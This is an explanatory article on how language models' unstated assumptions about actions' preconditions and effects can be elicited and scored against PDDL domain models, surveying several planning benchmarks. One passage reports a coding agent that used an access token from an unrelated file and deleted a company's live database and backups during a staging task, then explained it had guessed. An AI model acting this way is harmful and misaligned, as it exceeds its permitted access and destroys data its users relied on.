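# Testing what a language model assumes about a task before letting it plan

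## What a written domain model contains and what a language model leaves unstated

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. A classical planning program works from a domain model, a written description of a task's objects, facts and actions, including what each action requires and changes. Somebody writes this description before planning starts, and anyone who knows the notation can read it and object to it.

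Large language models also plan. Given a request in ordinary prose, a language model produces a list of steps, and companies now let software agents built on these models carry the steps out. The list comes without a written domain model, but the steps still depend on certain conditions, such as a truck being able to make two trips on one tank of fuel. A condition that nobody has written down is an implicit assumption. With no domain model to consult, people have to find these assumptions by questioning and testing the language model.

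### A delivery domain with three actions

The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, defined it for that year's planning competition so that researchers could run their planners on the same problems and compare results. A PDDL file describes states with predicates, which are properties or relations such as "package p is at location l". A predicate applied to particular objects is a fact, and a state determines whether each fact is true or false. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action can occur, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false.

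Here is a complete domain model for a small delivery business. Words that begin with a question mark are variables, and `not` in an effect makes a fact false.

```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types package truck location)
  (:predicates (package_at ?p - package ?l - location)
               (truck_at ?t - truck ?l - location)
               (in_truck ?p - package ?t - truck)
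               (has_fuel ?t - truck))

  (:action load_truck
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?l - location)
    :precondition (and (package_at ?p ?l) (truck_at ?t ?l))
    :effect (and (in_truck ?p ?t) (not (package_at ?p ?l))))

  (:action drive
    :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - location)
    :precondition (and (truck_at ?t ?from) (has_fuel ?t))
    :effect (and (truck_at ?t ?to) (not (truck_at ?t ?from))
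                 (not (has_fuel ?t))))

  (:action unload_truck
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?l - location)
    :precondition (and (in_truck ?p ?t) (truck_at ?t ?l))
    :effect (and (package_at ?p ?l) (not (in_truck ?p ?t)))))
```

`drive` lets a truck go from one place to another if it is at the first place and has fuel. Afterwards, the truck is at the second place and its tank is empty.

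A separate problem file supplies the objects, the starting state and the goal. In this example, the objects are one package, p1, one truck, t1, and two locations, the depot and the shop. With these objects, the four predicates yield six possible facts, three of which are true at the start: the package is at the depot, the truck is at the depot, and the truck has fuel. The goal is for the package to be at the shop.

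A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds, and working out what each action does is bookkeeping. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, give the usual formal version. An action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set add(*a*) of facts that it makes true, and a set del(*a*) of facts that it makes false. If *s* is the set of facts true now, the action is possible only when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is

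*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

Three steps deliver the package:

| Step | Preconditions to check | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | package_at p1 depot; truck_at t1 depot; has_fuel t1 |
| load_truck p1 t1 depot | package_at p1 depot; truck_at t1 depot | in_truck p1 t1; truck_at t1 depot; has_fuel t1 |
| drive t1 depot shop | truck_at t1 depot; has_fuel t1 | in_truck p1 t1; truck_at t1 shop |
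| unload_truck p1 t1 shop | in_truck p1 t1; truck_at t1 shop | package_at p1 shop; truck_at t1 shop |

A program can do this checking. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a plan checker that was used on several thousand plans from entrants to an international planning competition. It accepts a plan when each step's preconditions hold in the state where that step starts and the goal holds at the end. If the truck also had to finish at the depot, we might add a fourth step, `drive t1 shop depot`. The truck is at the shop, so one precondition holds, but the first trip made `has_fuel t1` false and nothing has restored it, so the checker rejects the plan at step four. VAL's repair advice would list `has_fuel t1` as the fact that has to become true and leave the user to find an action that achieves it. The delivery domain has no such action, because no effect in the file makes `has_fuel`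 true. A truck therefore gets one trip and no refill, which a reader can find out in half a minute without running a planner.

Ghallab and colleagues meant a PDDL file to hold the "physics" of a domain and no advice on how to plan in it. By convention, an action with no listed preconditions is always executable, and any fact that an action's effects leave out stays as it was. The file therefore contains every condition the planner uses, so a reader can spot missing rules as easily as check the stated ones. The delivery file doesn't limit how many packages fit in a truck, so a planner can load a thousand. It also lets a truck burn fuel by driving from the depot to the depot, a kind of move that a precondition rules out in the PDDL manual's example about carrying a briefcase between home and office. A file with a gap like the missing load limit is over-permissive, meaning that it allows actions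 the real task forbids.

A condition can restrict when an action is allowed or only what the action changes. In the briefcase example, putting an object into the briefcase has a conditional effect. The object goes in if it is in the same place as the briefcase; otherwise the action still runs but changes nothing. If the delivery file had treated fuel that way, the second `drive` would have been legal but left the truck at the shop, and the checker would have found the error only at the end, when the goal failed. A planning error that blocks no step but causes the plan to fail later is called a latent failure.

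A domain file can of course be wrong about the world. But whoever spots the mistake corrects it once, and every later plan benefits. Guan and colleagues rest much of their case for written models on this, since the alternative is to inspect and correct each plan as it comes. (Language models can draft such files themselves, a practice on which Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, survey about 80 papers and reports.)

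### Why a language model has no such page

A language model computes its plan using billions of numerical parameters, and no single one represents "driving needs fuel". The model does have a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action given the situation and the goal. But the model acquired that rule through training, and nobody can read the rule's conditions from the parameters the way they can read a precondition in a written domain model.

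Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters, on planning problems with known PDDL files until it produced correct plans almost every time on problems like those in its training. They then cut each plan off at a random step and listed every possible next action, legal and illegal. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the model's internal activations to tell whether an action was legal and which facts were true at that point. The probes could tell whether actions were legal and whether some, but not all, predicates were true. In some versions of the model, the activations separated legal from illegal actions even where the probabilities the model assigned to those actions did not. So a model may represent something like a precondition internally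 without following it in its output.

This is still far from a written domain model that a person can read. Training a probe requires a predicate and its correct values from the PDDL file, so a probe can confirm a condition someone has already thought of but cannot discover one that nobody has. Emami and colleagues also excluded the few plans that contained an illegal step, although those are the plans a worried user would most want explained.

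Putting the written domain model in the prompt does not ensure that a language model will follow it either. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four language models prose descriptions of every action's requirements and effects. They produced the descriptions from hidden PDDL files and validated every step against those files. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to submit a whole plan at once. When the models acted step by step and any illegal action ended the attempt, the best figure was 40%, and most of the failed attempts ended in a violated precondition. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and by now old, and the strongest current models would presumably do better. They could still break a rule, though, because a language model receives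 it only as more text in the prompt, whereas a classical planner cannot break a rule in its file.

### Three kinds of evidence

A language model's assumptions about a task are not written down, so an outsider has to infer them from the model's statements about actions and outcomes and from its plans.

A stated assumption is a model's answer to a direct question about what an action requires or changes. Asked about `drive`, a model might answer that the truck must have fuel and be at its starting point, and that afterwards it is at its destination. Such answers are easy to collect and look much like a PDDL action, but a model can give a sound description of an action and then plan without using it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues exclude model-written rationales from their scoring and note that a rationale need not reflect the computation behind an answer.

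A predicted outcome is a model's answer about what would result from given actions in a given state. Suppose truck t1 is at the depot with fuel in its tank, and the model is asked what the state will be after t1 drives to the shop and back. If it answers that the truck is at the depot with an empty tank, it has predicted that one tank of fuel covers two trips.

An enacted assumption is what would have to be true of the task for the model's plan to work. For example, if a problem describes truck t1 as out of fuel and the model's plan begins with `load_truck` and `drive`, the plan works only if a truck can drive without fuel. We infer this assumption from the plan alone, without asking the model about fuel. The term does not imply that the model stores a sentence about fuel. McCarthy observed in *Circumscription* (1980) that it is often useful to analyse a program's behaviour as if it believed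 certain sentences, even when it reaches its conclusions without manipulating sentences.

Kakas, Miller and Toni describe an older, related idea in *Planning with Incomplete Information*. They call a plan weak when it might reach its goal but is not guaranteed to. Such a plan depends on a set of assumptions that would make it safe if they were true. In their example, turning on a car starts the engine if there is petrol, but nobody knows whether there is any. The one-step plan of turning it on therefore depends on there being petrol at that moment. Filling the tank first removes this dependence. In their setting, the rules of the domain are written down and only facts about the situation are uncertain. With a language model, the rules are uncertain too, and a single plan often fits several possible rules. For example, a plan that drives t1 twice without refuelling would work if driving needed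 no fuel or if it left the tank full.

The three answers about t1 contradict one another. In the direct answer, a truck needs fuel to drive but driving uses none, so a truck with fuel can keep driving forever. In the prediction, a tank lasts two trips. In the plan, a truck can drive with an empty tank. All three are also wrong, because the delivery file allows one trip per tank. These examples are invented, and a good model may well get everything right in a domain this simple. But a language model's descriptions, predictions and plans need not agree, and even when they do, they can all make the same mistake about fuel.

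### Conditions that no list exhausts

No list of preconditions for a real action is ever complete, which McCarthy calls the qualification problem. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, but someone can always add another condition, such as that the boat has no leak or that no sea monster will swallow it, until the rule is almost impossible to apply. His remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for conjecturing that nothing prevents an action except what follows from the known facts. A new fact, such as a leak, can overturn the conjecture. A PDDL file avoids the problem by treating its listed preconditions as complete. If the file lists only `truck_at` and `has_fuel` for driving and has no predicate for roads, the planner cannot account for a closed road. A language model's training text does mention closed roads,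 but its plan may or may not allow for one. No set of questions to the model can cover every such condition, because there is always another that could be added.

The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged, as opposed to what it changes, which is easy enough to state. The problem surfaced in the 1960s, in an attempt to prove by logic that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up in conversation. The proof failed because no premise guaranteed that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number. Adding that premise fixes the proof, but with *n* actions and *m* changeable facts, one might need *m* × *n* such premises. The delivery domain has three actions and four predicates, and in six of the twelve pairs the action does not affect the predicate. For example, loading neither moves the truck nor uses fuel.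 PDDL's rule that unmentioned facts persist covers all six pairs. A language model's answer comes with no such rule, so if the answer is only that driving moves the truck, the reader cannot tell whether the model treats fuel as unaffected or merely omitted it.

### Why the assumptions matter before the work starts

People who carry out their own plans can leave most of this unexamined and notice the empty tank on the way out of the depot. Someone who hands over both the planning and the execution doesn't get that chance. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an account by Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. He said a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is used to test changes away from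 live data. The agent deleted the live database and all its volume-level backups in a single call to the hosting provider. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, adds that the agent had found the access token in an unrelated file.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, according to *AI agent goes rogue*. In planning terms, the agent was wrong about the effects of `delete`, which removed more facts than its answer allowed for. The agent gave this explanation after the damage was done, so it may not reflect what the agent assumed when it acted. The deletion itself is better evidence, because it made sense only if the volume held nothing that the live service needed. Asking the agent beforehand what the call would remove, or running a trial on a dummy volume,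 might have exposed the mistake before it did any damage. A checker like VAL could have caught it only if someone had already written a correct description of what deleting a volume does.

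## Asking the model to write down preconditions and effects

The simplest way to collect stated assumptions is to ask a language model for the preconditions and effects of each action before any planning starts. If it answers in PDDL, the answers form a domain model that a planner can use. Most researchers who have tried this wanted the domain models themselves, but their experiments still show how complete the language model's lists tend to be and which conditions it leaves out.

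### The procedure

The person asking begins by fixing a vocabulary, a list of predicates with a short explanation of each. Without one, a model might write `fuelled`, `tank_full` or `has_fuel`, and a program could not easily compare its answer with anyone else's. The prompt then gives the action's name and parameters. For `drive` in the delivery domain, it could read:

```
Domain: trucks deliver packages between locations.

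You may use these predicates:
(package_at ?p - package ?l - location): package p is at location l
(truck_at ?t - truck ?l - location): truck t is at location l
(in_truck ?p - package ?t - truck): package p is inside truck t
(has_fuel ?t - truck): truck t has fuel in its tank

Action: drive (?t - truck ?from ?to - location)

Write the preconditions and effects of this action in PDDL.
```

A parser checks the model's answer. If the PDDL is malformed, the model gets the parser's error message and tries again. This repair step matters most with weaker models. On *Text2World*, a benchmark of 103 domains from public collections, three rounds of repair raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's files that parsed from 48.5% to 72.3% (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

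A person who doesn't know PDDL can ask the model for prose instead, but a planner cannot use prose. In 2023, Guan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write PDDL and then translate it into English for the user. The user could reply, for example, that a mashed potato can no longer be picked up, and GPT-4 would correct the PDDL.

Their experiment was an early version of the whole procedure and covered 41 actions from three domains. They started with an empty predicate list and had GPT-4 add predicates as it went from action to action. Then they ran everything again with the full list in the prompt, because a predicate created for one action can reveal a condition on another. For instance, GPT-4 might omit the condition that some furniture must be open until the action of opening furniture has supplied a predicate for it. Experts marked 59 errors in GPT-4's output, compared with more than 350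 in GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Only three of the 59 were syntax errors, and the rest were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. In one case, GPT-4 omitted the precondition that nothing be stacked on top of an object the robot is about to pick up, although it already had predicates for stacking.

If the prompt spells out every condition of an action, the model only has to translate. A sparse prompt is a better test of what the model assumes, because the model has to fill the gaps itself. It is also closer to how people usually describe actions. Huang and Zhang (2024) point out in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* that a natural description of picking up a block would not mention that the hand is no longer empty. The models they tested scored lower as the descriptions became more natural.

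### Scoring the answer

Researchers score such a list against a reference, a domain model that a person has written and checked. The usual measure is F1, which they compute separately for preconditions and effects. For a single action, precision is the share of the model's conditions that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's conditions that the model listed. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

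F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It equals 1 only when the lists match exactly. The score for a domain is the average over its actions.

Suppose a model gets all three delivery actions right, except that its `drive` doesn't use up the fuel. The reference gives `drive` three effects: the truck is at the new place, it is no longer at the old one, and it has no fuel. The model lists only the first two, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. `load_truck` and `unload_truck` each score 1, so the average effect score is 0.93. The precondition score is 1. Yet a planner using this domain model would let the truck make any number of trips without refuelling. In a domain with ten actions, the same omission would leave an effect score of 0.98.

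A harmless mistake can count against the model as much as a harmful one. For example, if the model lists the truck being at the loading place as an effect of `load_truck`, nothing changes, because the truck already had to be there.

| Slip in the model's answer | Precondition F1 | Effect F1 | Consequence for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `drive` does not use up fuel | 1.00 | 0.93 | One tank lasts forever |
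| `load_truck` restates where the truck is | 1.00 | 0.93 | None |
| `drive` does not require fuel | 0.89 | 1.00 | A truck can drive on an empty tank |

Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, made the same complaint about a simpler measure that counts the conditions on which two versions of an action differ. They proposed comparing which plans the two domain models allow. A planner solves the same problems in both, and a checker such as VAL tests each plan in the other domain model. If any plan fails, the two domain models are not equivalent.

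In the delivery example, the three-step plan of loading, driving and unloading works in both versions. The model's flawed version also allows a four-step plan in which the truck is loaded, drives from the depot to the depot, drives to the shop and is unloaded. In the reference version, that plan fails at step three because the first drive emptied the tank. Every plan that works in the reference version also works in the model's version, but not the other way round, so the model's version is over-permissive. If the reverse were true, it would be too restrictive.

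Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a flawed version can pass. If the planner returned only the shortest plan for each problem, it would never produce the trip from depot to depot, and the flaw would go unnoticed. The test would also leave out the most revealing problem, in which the truck has to return to the depot after the delivery, because Oswald and colleagues use only problems that the reference can solve. They therefore call agreement on plans necessary but not sufficient for equivalence. Such agreement is still a stricter standard than valid PDDL. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models. Most wrote actions that parsed and fitted the domain, but notably fewer of those actions were equivalent to the originals.

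Both scores need a reference, and someone with a new task doesn't have one. Using a second language model as a judge is a poor substitute. Hu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write domain models and then compared a language model's verdicts on the actions with those of human annotators. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scored experiments do give someone with a new task an idea of how far to trust an unchecked list.

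### ALPSBench: 24 domains that no model had seen

The best evidence on unfamiliar tasks comes from *ALPSBench*, a workshop paper by Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues at the automated planning conference ICAPS 2026. They wrote 24 new domains, such as a laundromat, a pizza kitchen and a fire brigade. Eight are easy, and eight are of medium difficulty, with spatial puzzles or resources that run out. In the eight hard ones, an action's effects can depend on the circumstances or apply to every object of a kind. They tested nine models, none newer than 2025: five from OpenAI, including GPT-5-mini, two from DeepSeek and two from Mistral.

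Every prompt contained a summary of the domain and a list of types and predicates with explanations. The prompts differed in how they described each action. "Skeleton" gave only the name and parameters. "Base" added one sentence, for example that a firefighter lifts debris at a location. "Flipped" also named the preconditions that the action makes false, in this case that there is debris at the location and, loosely, that the firefighter isn't already carrying any. A Flipped description of `drive` would mention the truck's starting point and its fuel, since driving changes both.

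The models wrote the actions in three ways: each in isolation, all at once, or one at a time with the chance to revise earlier ones. They had up to three rounds of syntax repair. The table shows the best score any model achieved with any method, and the average of all nine models with the method that allowed revision.

| Description of the action | Best precondition F1 | Best effect F1 | Average precondition F1 | Average effect F1 |
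|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | 70.6% | 79.1% | 57.6% | 64.2% |
| Base | 68.9% | 78.3% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| Flipped | 82.6% | 95.9% | 69.3% | 81.3% |

The Skeleton and Base results are almost the same. Adding a sentence about what the action does made no measurable difference, presumably because a name like `pickup-debris` already conveys most of what the sentence says. The Skeleton answers therefore come close to showing what a model assumes about an action before anyone explains it. However, some of the answers may not reflect prior assumptions, because the summary of the fire-brigade domain states that a firefighter carrying debris has to put it down before moving. A model could have copied that condition instead of supplying it.

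Some of the large jump to Flipped is probably an artefact. GPT-5-mini's score for parameters also rose, from 83% to 100%, even though every prompt listed the parameters. The Flipped percentages are also multiples of 1/16, while the others are multiples of 1/24, which suggests the Flipped averages leave out the eight hard domains.

The equivalence test was much harder to pass. For each easy and medium domain, a planner generated up to 100 plans for each of two problems, and VAL checked them in both directions. GPT-5-mini did best, with 5 of the 16 domains equivalent to the reference, when it worked with Skeleton descriptions and wrote all the actions at once. Under those conditions its files parsed in 23 of 24 domains, so valid PDDL was a poor guide to whether the rules were right.

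That planner could not handle the hard domains, so for those the researchers took four problems per domain, used Skeleton descriptions, and checked whether a plan from the reference worked in the model's version and vice versa. The open model gpt-oss-120b did best, with both plans passing on 34.4% of problems. Across all nine models, the most common mismatch was an over-permissive domain model, one that accepted the reference's plan but produced a plan that the reference rejected. The true share of such mismatches may be higher, since a domain model that lacks a rule can pass if its single plan doesn't happen to break that rule.

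The F1 scores are consistent with this, since most models scored higher on effects than on preconditions. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that an action's description implies its effects more directly. "Pick up the debris" implies that the debris ends up in someone's hands, but not that the hands had to be free. A missing precondition is harder for a person reading the model's list to catch than a wrong one, because they have to supply it from their own knowledge of the task.

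### Finding planted errors

Perhaps a language model could do that proofreading. The second part of ALPSBench tests this with 120 problems from the medium domains, each in three formats. The researchers took an action and either left it intact or planted an error. They might add a spurious condition, delete a real one, or put a precondition among the effects with its truth value reversed. The model saw the rest of the domain and had to answer yes or no, choose from several options, or name the faulty condition itself. These are the average scores of the nine models without worked examples:

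| Format | Added condition | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.0% | 70.5% |
| Multiple choice | 69.8% | 75.3% |
| Name the condition | 54.9% | 44.5% |

Missing conditions were harder for models to identify than spurious ones when the model had to answer yes or no or name the condition. One would expect this, because a spurious condition is in the text for the model to examine, while the model has to supply a missing one from its own idea of what the action involves. Tantakoun and colleagues write that missing conditions gave the lowest accuracy in every format, but their averages show the opposite for multiple choice. There, the missing condition was among the options, and models recognised it more often than a spurious one. Two worked examples also nearly closed the gap in naming the condition, to 54.8% against 54.2%. So models could often recognise that a condition belonged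 to an action even when they could not produce it unaided. Asking about a specific condition, such as whether driving needs fuel, is therefore better than asking whether anything is missing.

Open questions about omissions also lead models to report errors that aren't there. In the yes-or-no format, models flagged 29% of the sound actions and overlooked 12% of the faulty ones. These false alarms account for part of the low score on missing conditions. The nine models gave 85 wrong answers to those questions but overlooked only 50 errors in the entire yes-or-no test, so at least 35 of the 85 wrongly claimed that a complete action lacked something. A user who asks whether a list is complete should expect some invented conditions along with the real ones.

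Newer models do far better at this kind of repair. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, used 12 competition domains with preconditions and effects removed or added at random. In one set-up, the models received only the damaged file and had to infer each action's purpose from the names. F1 measures how closely the proposed repairs match the correct ones. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.38, and the best model from 2025 scored 0.53. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, scored 0.87.

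Even so, GLM 5.2's repaired domain models passed only 82% of the tests on average. The tests were plans that should work and plans that should fail at a particular step. In the Thoughtful domain, the pass rate was 6%. As in the delivery example, a few wrong conditions can spoil a domain model with a good score.

### What newer models leave out

ALPSBench's results may be out of date, since some 2026 experiments on writing whole domain models report higher scores. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, gave DeepSeek-v4-flash and GPT-5-mini only brief descriptions of how each action changes the situation, with no predicates. Their system has the model draft each action, checks it for errors, runs planners on the result and sends any failures back for revision. On average across ten competition domains, the two models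 recovered 98% and 99% of the reference's preconditions, and both recovered 97% of its effects.

GPT-5-mini was also tested in ALPSBench, where its precondition F1 with Skeleton descriptions was about 65%. Liu and colleagues got a higher score from the same model, but their test was easier. They measured only recall, so superfluous conditions didn't lower the score, and they accepted a predicate with a different name if two of them agreed that it meant the same thing. Their system also gave the model more help, and they used well-known domains, which GPT-5-mini may have known already.

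High recall did not guarantee a working domain model either. In Barman, a domain about mixing cocktails whose reference has 109 preconditions and effects, GPT-5-mini recovered 93% of the preconditions and 92% of the effects, but a planner using its version could solve only 33% of the test problems. With DeepSeek-v4-flash's version, the planner solved 47%. In a domain called Movie, both models missed 15% of the effects, yet the planner still solved every problem. However, Liu and colleagues count a problem as solved if the planner finds a plan in the language model's own version of the domain, and leaving out a precondition can only make that easier.

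*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) avoided this weakness by running the finished plans in simulated environments that enforce the real rules. It also gives the language model no predicates, preconditions or effects, and lets the model write, test and edit the PDDL until it accepts the result. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the system produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems.

One of Laule and colleagues' four test domains, Ring and Peg, was new. In it, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs, and the description doesn't mention that a ring can't be moved while another is on top of it. DeepSeek often left that condition out, as GPT-4 had done with stacked objects three years earlier. PDDLCoder normally has a language model review each plan against the task description, without seeing the PDDL. When Laule and colleagues removed this reviewer, success on Ring and Peg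 dropped from 93.3% to 40%. The reviewer could often spot a step that tried to move a trapped ring, even though the same model had left the condition out when writing the requirements for picking up a ring.

Results for the leading commercial models are scarcer. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) covers GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but only for problem files, not action rules. In most classical settings, nearly all of the files these models wrote were usable, though how closely they matched the reference files varied more. The best current models very likely also write better action rules than the models tested in ALPSBench, but how many preconditions they still leave out in unfamiliar domains is not yet known.

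### The vocabulary shapes the answer

A model can write down only the conditions that the allowed predicates can express. In an example prompt from Oswald and colleagues, the action is flying an airplane from one airport to another. The allowed predicates cover which city a place is in, where an object is, and which vehicle a package is in. The reference answer's only precondition is that the airplane is at the departure airport. Even a model that would never plan a flight without fuel or a pilot could not include those conditions here, so leaving out fuel is not evidence that it assumes airplanes need none.

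A vocabulary can also reveal the answer. The sample prompt for `drive` contains the predicate `has_fuel`, whose only sensible use is as a condition on driving. A model that lists it may not have included fuel without the hint. The second pass in Guan and colleagues' procedure deliberately uses this effect to get a better domain model. Someone who wants to know what the model would have assumed on its own should ask in free prose first and introduce the predicates afterwards.

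Letting the model invent its predicates removes both problems but makes scoring harder. People then have to decide whether `tray_at_kitchen` in one version means the same as `tray_at` in another, as Liu and colleagues did, or judge the domain model by its plans alone, as Laule and colleagues did.

### Memorised domains

If a domain file was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the file. Its answer will then be correct, but will tell us little about what the model would assume about a real delivery business. This is a real possibility for the competition domains, which researchers have reused for decades. Tantakoun and colleagues say in their survey of planning models that every modern language model should have been trained on some PDDL, and *ALPSBench* notes that chatbots now often reproduce whole domains, such as the block-stacking domain Blocksworld, without being asked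 to.

Hu and colleagues measured contamination by giving GPT-4 the first 20 tokens of a domain file (a token is a word or part of one) and letting it write the rest. They looked for runs of ten tokens that matched the original, allowing up to four mismatches. The contamination rate was 0.47 for domains from earlier studies, including the one by Guan and colleagues, and 0.04 for their own collection. Most of the errors in that less familiar collection were missing preconditions or effects. DeepSeek-R1, the best model they tested, scored below 60% F1 on both preconditions and effects before any syntax repair.

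One common check is to replace every name with nonsense. Huang and Zhang tested GPT-4o on a version of Blocksworld disguised this way, and its PDDL led to a correct plan for 70 of 100 problems. However, their descriptions spelled out every precondition and effect, so the model only had to translate them. With Skeleton descriptions, the check would remove the assumptions it is supposed to measure, since a model that sees only a nonsense name has nothing to base them on. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out one competition domain for a similar reason, because its names are deliberately misleading. They also warn that their models may have memorized some of the repairs.

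Writing new rules in ordinary words, as in ALPSBench, avoids this difficulty but takes more work. The work also has to be repeated, because a published domain can end up in the next model's training data. ALPSBench plans to keep its reference files private, publish only the descriptions and add new domains periodically.

### A good list need not guide the plan

A model may break a precondition that it has listed itself, just as the models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested broke preconditions given in their prompts. A model can also follow a rule that it leaves out of its list, as DeepSeek v4 Flash evidently did with trapped rings in Ring and Peg. When DeepSeek planned directly, reasoning step by step and writing no PDDL, 96.7% of its plans worked. The domain models it wrote for the same problems, without a reviewer, led to working plans only 40% of the time.

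## Asking what would happen if the situation or the rules were different

Asking about a particular case can bring out a rule that a model omits from its written list, such as the one about trapped rings. The questioner describes a peg with one ring on top of another and asks whether the arm can take the lower one, rather than asking for everything a move requires. Anyone who knows the task can judge the answer without knowing PDDL or having a reference file.

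### Eight questions about actions and plans

In *ACPBench*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) broke planning down into seven kinds of question, each with a yes-or-no and a multiple-choice version. They generated the questions from PDDL files for 13 domains, so planning software could work out the right answers. Their follow-up, *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), makes the model produce the answer itself and adds an eighth kind of question, about the best next action.

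Here are all eight in the delivery domain. Unless otherwise stated, the package and the truck are at the depot, the truck has fuel, and the goal is to get the package to the shop.

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | Load p1; drive to the shop; drive from the depot to the depot |
| Progression | What changes if t1 drives to the shop? | t1 is now at the shop, no longer at the depot, and has no fuel |
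| Reachability | t1 has driven to the shop without p1. Name a fact that can never become true now. | p1 is at the shop (among others) |
| Action reachability | Name an action that can never become possible. | Drive from the shop to the depot |
| Validation | Which step fails first: load, drive, unload, drive back? | The fourth |
| Justification | Shorten this plan: load, unload, load, drive, unload. | Load, drive, unload |
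| Landmarks | What must become true in every successful plan? | p1 is in t1 (or t1 is at the shop) |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Load p1 |

The reachability question is a good test of what a model assumes about fuel. If the model answers that the truck can go back for the package, it must be assuming that a tank lasts more than one trip or that the truck can refuel. Action reachability is harder because the model has to consider the preconditions together. The truck can be at the shop and can have fuel, but never both at once.

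Checking an open-ended answer sometimes requires a planner. If the model's answer is a fact that can supposedly never become true, the checker runs a planner with that fact as the goal, and any plan it finds proves the answer wrong. A similar test works for landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. To test whether package p1 must be in truck t1 at some point, the checker adds a fact meaning "p1 has never been in t1", which starts true and becomes false when p1 is loaded into t1. The checker also adds this fact to the goal. If the altered problem has no plan, every plan that delivers the package must put it in the truck.

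### How well models answer

The original multiple-choice questions are no longer much of a challenge. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview already answered 87% of them correctly in 2024. The open questions are harder. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores on them in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They tested only open-weight models, citing cost and reproducibility. The table compares o1-preview with Qwen3.5-27B, one of the larger models they tested, when Qwen reasons before answering. The set-ups differed, so small gaps in scores mean little.

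| Task | o1-preview | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | 89% | 76% |
| Validation | 26% | 93% |
| Reachability | 66% | 57% |
| Landmarks | 56% | 54% |
| Applicability | 44% | 39% |
| Action reachability | 12% | 7% |

Some of these failures reveal little about a model's assumptions. When o1-preview named the wrong failing step, it was off by exactly one step in 86% of cases, which looks more like miscounting than a missing precondition. Applicability questions give credit only for a list of every possible action and no others, so in the delivery domain, a model that left out the pointless drive from the depot to the depot would score zero.

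The progression errors are more informative. In a domain about planetary rovers, o1-preview missed that taking a picture leaves the camera uncalibrated, and it wrongly treated sending rock data to the lander as emptying the rover's store. The standard prompts describe each domain in prose and don't spell out every precondition and effect, so a model has to fill in some rules itself. When Kokel and colleagues added the PDDL files to the prompt, the progression score of another model, DeepSeek V3, rose from 76% to 88%. This suggests that many of its errors came from not knowing the rules, though it still made mistakes when the prompt included them.

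Questions are much easier for a model when it can choose from given answers. On action reachability, the models that Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested got 69% of multiple-choice questions right but only about 3% of open ones. ALPSBench showed the same gap for missing preconditions, so a correct yes-or-no answer doesn't mean the model would have thought of the condition on its own.

A model may have the relevant information even when it answers wrongly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3.5 models to judge proposed answers. On progression questions, the probes were right 88% of the time, and in 45% of cases a probe was right where the model's own verdict was wrong.

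*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence on leading commercial models. It asks them about Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens sit in places, and transitions remove tokens from some places and add them to others. The truck's fuel, for example, could be a single token that `drive` removes and nothing puts back. The questions include whether a given transition can ever occur and whether the system can reach a state in which no transition can occur. The prompt contains all the rules, and the places and transitions have arbitrary labels, so knowledge of trucks neither helps nor hinders the model.

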